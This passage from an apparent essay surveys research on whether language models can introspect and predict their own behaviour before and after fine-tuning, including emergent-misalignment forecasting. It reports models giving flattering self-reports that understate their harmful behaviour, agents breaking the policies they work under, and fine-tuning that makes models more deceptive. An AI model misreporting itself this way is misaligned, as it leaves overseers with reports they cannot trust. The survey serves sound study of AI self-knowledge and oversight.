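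Müller hopes to support the theory's stranger predictions indirectly, through its success in ordinary physics. But the theory is built to agree with existing physics in ordinary situations, so most such successes would support the usual view just as much.

The theory also gives few numerical predictions. A different choice of universal computer changes the weights by up to a constant factor, and Müller counts as predictions only those results that don't depend on the choice. The choice usually matters little once the record is long. But programs that match on Freya's whole past and differ on her first duplication keep the same relative odds, which depend on the choice of computer. Cai had the same difficulty with bridges that differed only on a state it had never been in. Freya also lacks a full description of her own self state, so in practice she has only a rule of thumb that simpler futures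 are likelier.

The theory has odder consequences for the dying patient, because her future depends entirely on her present self state. If the company is a fraud and will never run the simulation, but the fraud has left no trace in her brain, she is exactly as likely to wake up in a simulation as she would be with an honest company. Her chance of experiencing nothing more is zero, because the formula for $P$ scales up the chances of the next bit until they add up to 1. This removes the shortfall that Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret as the chance of death. In 2017 Müller listed "subjective immortality" among the theory's predictions, but it follows from the assumption that every state has a successor, which is what someone who fears that hers won't have one is questioning.

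Müller doesn't answer Helen's question. In the August talk, he says that his considerations apply only to "speakable" observations, meaning roughly those that a person could report, and not to qualia. The chips would leave everything Helen could report unchanged.

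## Language models predicting themselves before and after retraining

Researchers have tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour and report their own internal states. These tests can show whether a model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack, which is very hard to test in people. They don't show whether the model has experiences, because a model that feels nothing could still predict all its answers correctly, and one that has experiences could predict them badly.

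A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that set the strength of its connections. Engineers can fine-tune a finished model by training it further on selected examples, which changes its weights. If they copy the weights first, they can fine-tune one copy, leave the other alone, and ask both the same questions. They know that the two copies started out identical, whereas Holland's experimenters had to assume that their two units were alike.

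### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Felix Binder and colleagues introduced the standard test in *Looking Inward* (2024). Suppose they want to know whether Llama, a model from Meta, can predict itself better than OpenAI's GPT-4o can predict it:

1. They give Llama many prompts and record its answers.
2. They fine-tune Llama to answer hypothetical questions about itself, such as what the second character of its answer to a certain prompt would be.
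3. They fine-tune GPT-4o to answer the same questions about Llama, using the same record.
4. They ask both models about prompts that were not in the training.

Both models have learned from the same evidence about Llama. If Llama does better, it has presumably used something besides that evidence, such as the processes that would produce the answer. Binder and colleagues ran comparisons like this with GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that models predicted themselves better than other models did, even when the other model was generally stronger.

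They then fine-tuned a self-predicting model again to change its behaviour, and its predictions remained accurate. A model that had only memorised its record would have kept predicting its old behaviour, so this is good evidence against memorisation. But the model made these predictions after the change, like a patient who can say how she would react now that she has the implant. To decide whether to have it, she needed to predict those reactions beforehand.

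The advantage was also limited to simple tasks. It vanished on more complex ones and on tasks too different from those in the training.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) offers another explanation for the gap. Two models with different training histories may learn different things from the same record, so GPT-4o could fail because it is too different from Llama, even if Llama had no special access to itself. A model very similar to Llama might do just as well as Llama.

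They therefore compared 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways, without any fine-tuning. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to a grammatical sentence $S_1$ and an ungrammatical one $S_2$:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2).$$

If the model makes "The cats sleep" eight times as probable as "The cats sleeps", the difference in log probability is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The other measure is the difference in log probability between the answers "1" and "2" when the model is asked which sentence is better English.

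Song and colleagues then correlated each model's answers with every model's probabilities, including its own. If models can introspect, a model's answers should correlate with its own probabilities more strongly than similarity alone would predict. On the 294 sentence pairs that divided the models, the correlation rose with similarity, but it was not higher than similarity predicted when both measures came from the same model. A very similar model's answers predicted a model's probabilities about as well as the model's own answers did. A second experiment, on predicting words, had the same outcome. The models generally got the grammar right, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions.

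This means that a fair test needs an outside predictor as similar to the target as possible. It doesn't refute Binder and colleagues, whose models showed an advantage after training in self-prediction.

### Mixed results since 2025

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, fine-tuned models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) affect one another, and which words in a prompt influenced an answer. They checked the descriptions against the results of standard methods for examining a network from outside. A model trained to explain itself generally did so more accurately than a different model trained to explain it, even if the other model was much more capable.

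*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, each once on data about itself and once on data about the other model. Training helped a lot, but the cross-trained model matched the self-trained one in both cases.

The two results may be compatible. Another model can learn how a model responds to prompts from enough examples. Explaining that model's activations may be harder, because they are in a format that the model's own network was built to process and the other model's network doesn't use. Nobody seems to have tested whether this accounts for the difference.

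*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds an advantage for behaviour too. Models explained their answers, and the experimenters measured how much each explanation helped other models predict what the first model would do next. A model's own explanations helped more than those from outside models, including stronger ones. Some models might have benefited from seeing their own written reasoning, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce any. However, the outside models came from different model families, so the objection about similarity fully applies.

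*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also claims that the most advanced models have privileged access, but adds that introspective performance doesn't carry over easily between models or tasks.

### What should count as introspection

Part of the disagreement is about how to define introspection. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comșa and Murray Shanahan proposed a "lightweight" definition, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and that state helped cause the description. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. A model that writes a wild sentence, rereads it and concludes that its temperature must be high would count as introspecting.

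Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object with the example of a sleeping man. An experimenter takes his temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. He can now correctly report a fever, but he hasn't introspected, since anyone could have read the thermometer. They propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about an internal state than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. This resembles the traditional idea of privileged access, except that it limits how much computation the outsider can use.

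They repeated the temperature test on four models from OpenAI and Google. The models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They were no more accurate about their own temperature than about that of other models. This fits Gilbert Ryle's view of self-knowledge, since the models found out about themselves in the same way they would find out about anyone else.

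Temperature is a harsh test, though, because the software applies it after the network has computed the probabilities of the next word, so the network contains no direct trace of it. A model's failure to report a setting it cannot sense is weak evidence about whether it can report states inside the network.

### Detecting a concept that researchers have inserted

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested reports about such states in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). Roughly, he found the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activations while the model was processing something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything.

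In one version of the test, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that an experimenter can inject "thoughts" and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The other half serve as controls, because without them a model that always answered yes would appear to detect every injection.

Lindsey found that models can sometimes detect and name a concept he has inserted. In one trial, he inserted the concept of writing in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought. The timing matters because an inserted concept also affects what a model writes. If Claude had written about shouting first, it could have inferred the insertion from its own text, as any reader could. Lindsey is more sceptical about details such as Claude's description of the thought as "overly intense", which may have been an embellishment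 that the prompt encouraged.

A model may also notice that something is odd without knowing what, as Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues. A patient in a similar position could tell that the implant was on but not what it was doing to her.

It was unclear whether the ability to detect artificial insertions was related to the ability to report ordinary states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a partial connection, since some of the components that detect anomalies also help a model report signals that arise during its normal work. The paper draws no conclusion about privileged access in models without interventional training. According to the paper, testing for such access would require training a different model to predict the original model's responses, which is the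 control Binder and colleagues used.

### Describing a trait acquired in training

A model that detects an inserted concept is reporting a temporary change. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues asked whether models could also report a lasting one. They fine-tuned some models on risky choices and others on insecure code. According to *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, the models could describe these tendencies when asked. Song, Mahowald and Hu give the example of a model trained on insecure code that stated, "The code I write is insecure."

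A fine-tuned model might be able to describe its new behavior accurately without examining itself. Bozoukov and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's activations could capture this ability. Fine-tuning may therefore shift the activations in one direction that makes the model both choose risky options and correctly describe itself as risk-seeking.

Anthropic concludes that models have some privileged access to what they have learned but that their reports are often unreliable. To make these reports more reliable, its researchers developed the introspection adapter. They fine-tune many copies of a model, each to have a different known behaviour, and train one small set of extra weights that makes every copy describe its own behaviour. They then attach these weights to a newly fine-tuned copy, which may have a kind of behaviour that the training didn't include.

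The adapter combines direct self-knowledge with reasoning from other minds. The new copy can report on itself only because evidence from other altered copies shows how changes in the weights correspond to changes in behaviour. Rob's bridge hypotheses likewise depended on evidence from users of the drug.

### Models that describe AI systems in general

A model's description of itself may be accurate but contain little information specific to that model. If most AI assistants are polite, a model that predicts it will be polite may only be repeating what it has read about AI assistants. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested for this in twelve model configurations from six laboratories, using nine behavioural evaluations.

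In one evaluation, a model answers questions in various school and university subjects, and the experimenters push back when it is right. They record how often it abandons a correct answer in each subject. They also ask it to predict these rates, then correlate the predictions with what it did. Some versions of the question ask about the model itself and others about "capable AI agents in general". The correlations, averaged over models and evaluations, were low:

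| Basis for the prediction | Whom the question was about | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other conditions | The model itself | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by a different model | The model under test | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | The model itself | 0.24 |
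| The exact test questions | AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions, average of other models' answers | Each of those models | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of other models | No question asked | 0.53 |

Removing the self from the question did not make the answers less accurate. The average of the other models' answers appears to predict behaviour even better, but that comparison is slightly unfair because averaging reduces noise. Blandfort and Pawar avoided this problem by also comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the other models' behaviour.

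Self-AIXI could learn about itself only from its own record. For these models, such a record was more useful to Claude Sonnet 4, an outside model, than to the model that produced it.

There was something for the models to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of each behaviour was specific to a model. If $r$ is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and $c$ is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, the specific share is

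$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $c=0.9$, for example, the share is 56%. It was about 4% for which subjects a model finds hard, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and up to about 97% for whether an agent breaks the policies it works under. On one of the policy evaluations, other models' behaviour was useless as a guide, with a correlation of −0.09, but the model's own prediction was hardly better at 0.11. (The model saw only the start of what could be a long interaction, which made this forecast difficult for anyone.)

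The most advanced models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably more accurate in their self-reports than the smaller models, though they were somewhat better at predicting AI systems in general.

Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. People who believe they drive better than average make a similar mistake.

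Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour. Suppose a model gives up 30% of its correct answers under pressure. Engineers train it to answer "30%" when asked how often it does this, and the training lowers the rate to 20%. The model's answer now fits its old behaviour better than its current behaviour. Further rounds of training might bring the stated and actual rates together, if each round changed the behaviour less than the last.

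Binder and colleagues' model could still predict itself after its behaviour was changed, so the results seem to conflict. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a plausible explanation. A model may be able to work out its answer to one prompt in a single run of its network, and if so, training can teach it to report that answer. But no single run contains the rate at which it gives way across hundreds of questions. The model can report that rate only if it has learned it as a fact, and retraining can make that fact out of date.

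### Forecasting the effect of training before it happens

An agent considering a change to itself needs to predict the effects beforehand. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They were concerned with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow flaw, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated ways.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 17 models on 32 sets of examples and measured 16 kinds of bad behaviour before and after. A typical forecasting question is whether fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on flattering business advice will make it more deceptive. They tested each kind of behaviour with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one bad answer, and counted an increase only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training causes.

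A forecaster's score is how often it gave a higher forecast to a case where the bad behaviour increased than to a case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Models that read 100 of the training examples and forecast the effects of the training on themselves scored 0.448. Only 95 of the 426 test cases involved an increase, so this score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Leading models given the same information scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when forecasting for other models.

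This result may not count against direct self-knowledge. Chen and colleagues point out that the models under test were weaker than the outsiders and may just be worse forecasters. Having equally capable models forecast for one another would help separate poor self-knowledge from poor forecasting.

A method that relied on other models' histories scored 0.801. It uses four numbers, each measured in standard deviations from the average:

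- $\alpha$, how often this kind of bad behaviour increased in earlier fine-tuning runs on weaker models
- $B$, how strongly the examples push towards whichever bad behaviour they encourage most, as judged by an AI system that reads them
- $\gamma$, how strongly they push towards the behaviour in question
- $b$, how often the model already behaves this way

The method adds these up with weights fitted to the earlier runs and converts the total into a probability:

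$$z=-1.97+0.96\alpha+2.40B-0.50\gamma-0.19b,\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When all four are average, $p$ is 12%. If $B$ and $\gamma$ are both one standard deviation higher (they nearly always rise together), it is 48%. If only $\alpha$ is higher, it is 27%. If only $b$ is higher, it is 10%, so $b$, the one fact about the individual model's past, makes almost no difference. The weight on $b$ is negative partly because the increase is measured from a higher starting point when a model already behaves badly.

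The method also beat forecasters that had access to results from weaker models trained on the *same* examples. Evidence from models that had undergone the same training was therefore less useful than a rule learned from other training, though the forecasters may simply have used that evidence badly. These results come from small fine-tuning runs of 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers are an imperfect guide to how a model behaves in conversation.

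Other researchers have predicted the effects of training from the untrained model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how far a prompt lay from the centre of the training examples in those activations. The closer the prompt was, the worse the model's response to it became after training. The activations therefore contain information about how training will change the model. An outsider with access to them can use this information, but the model may not be able to put it into words.

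*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a way to forecast how training will change a model's behaviour. The experimenters average the model's representations of the training examples, add the result to the untrained model's activations, and observe what it does. In one test, they forecast that a behaviour would occur 23% of the time after training, and it occurred 63% of the time. They got the direction of the change right, while methods that only searched the text of the examples predicted no change.

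Models also seem to be bad at predicting their behaviour from their own reasoning. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B-Think was much worse at forecasting its later behaviour from its written reasoning than leading models were from the same text. Those models are more capable in general, so this comparison has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues' self-forecasts.

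### Which minds a model may count as similar

A model that uses others to predict how a change will affect it must choose a reference class, as Nora had to when she looked at other people with cochlear implants. The options include humans, earlier versions of itself, other models in its family and copies of its own weights.

A model's training data describes humans more fully than any other kind of mind. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, the company expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, but calls sophisticated AIs "a genuinely new kind of entity". According to The Decoder, a news site, Anthropic also wants Claude to see itself as neither a science-fiction android nor a digital human. On that guidance, Claude shouldn't assume its situation mirrors a human's.

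This seems right for retraining, at least. No human has had an engineer adjust billions of connections to make a certain answer more likely, so in Holland's terms, humans can supply no outcome under the treatment. A model may still reasonably look to humans to learn what people mean by "regret" or "curiosity".

Earlier versions of a model have at least been through fine-tuning. But a model's training data can describe only systems that existed before it did, so a model that relies on what it has read about "itself" may be describing a predecessor. Blandfort and Pawar's fine-tuned models made this mistake after a single round of training. Settings also matter, since Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions with reasoning on and refused it with reasoning off.

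Models of the same family get some support from Song, Mahowald and Hu, who found that the more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. Similarity before a change doesn't guarantee a similar response to it, however. Among the 12 weaker models in Chen and colleagues' study, up to 40% of the variation in outcomes came from different models responding differently to the same examples. (The figure includes noise in the measurements, so the true share is lower.)

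Copies of a model's own weights are the closest class. Engineers can make a copy in minutes, whereas Paul dismissed Sally's perfect duplicate as science fiction. A copy running in another conversation can't help, because it hasn't been retrained either. But engineers can fine-tune a copy and see what happens before they do the same to the original. If they train both on the same examples in the same order with the same random numbers, they can expect nearly the same result.

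The duplicate's behaviour is better evidence than what it says about itself, since training can change that too. But its behaviour is informative only about situations like those in which someone has observed it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict how a model would behave in their evaluations by watching the same model in invented scenarios of the same kind. The correlation was 0.14, compared with 0.53 when they used the average behaviour of other models in the original scenarios. The invented scenarios may have been poor imitations, and they worked much better in one evaluation, where the correlation was 0.56. In most of the tests, though, other models' behaviour in the original scenarios was a better guide than the model's own behaviour in the invented ones.
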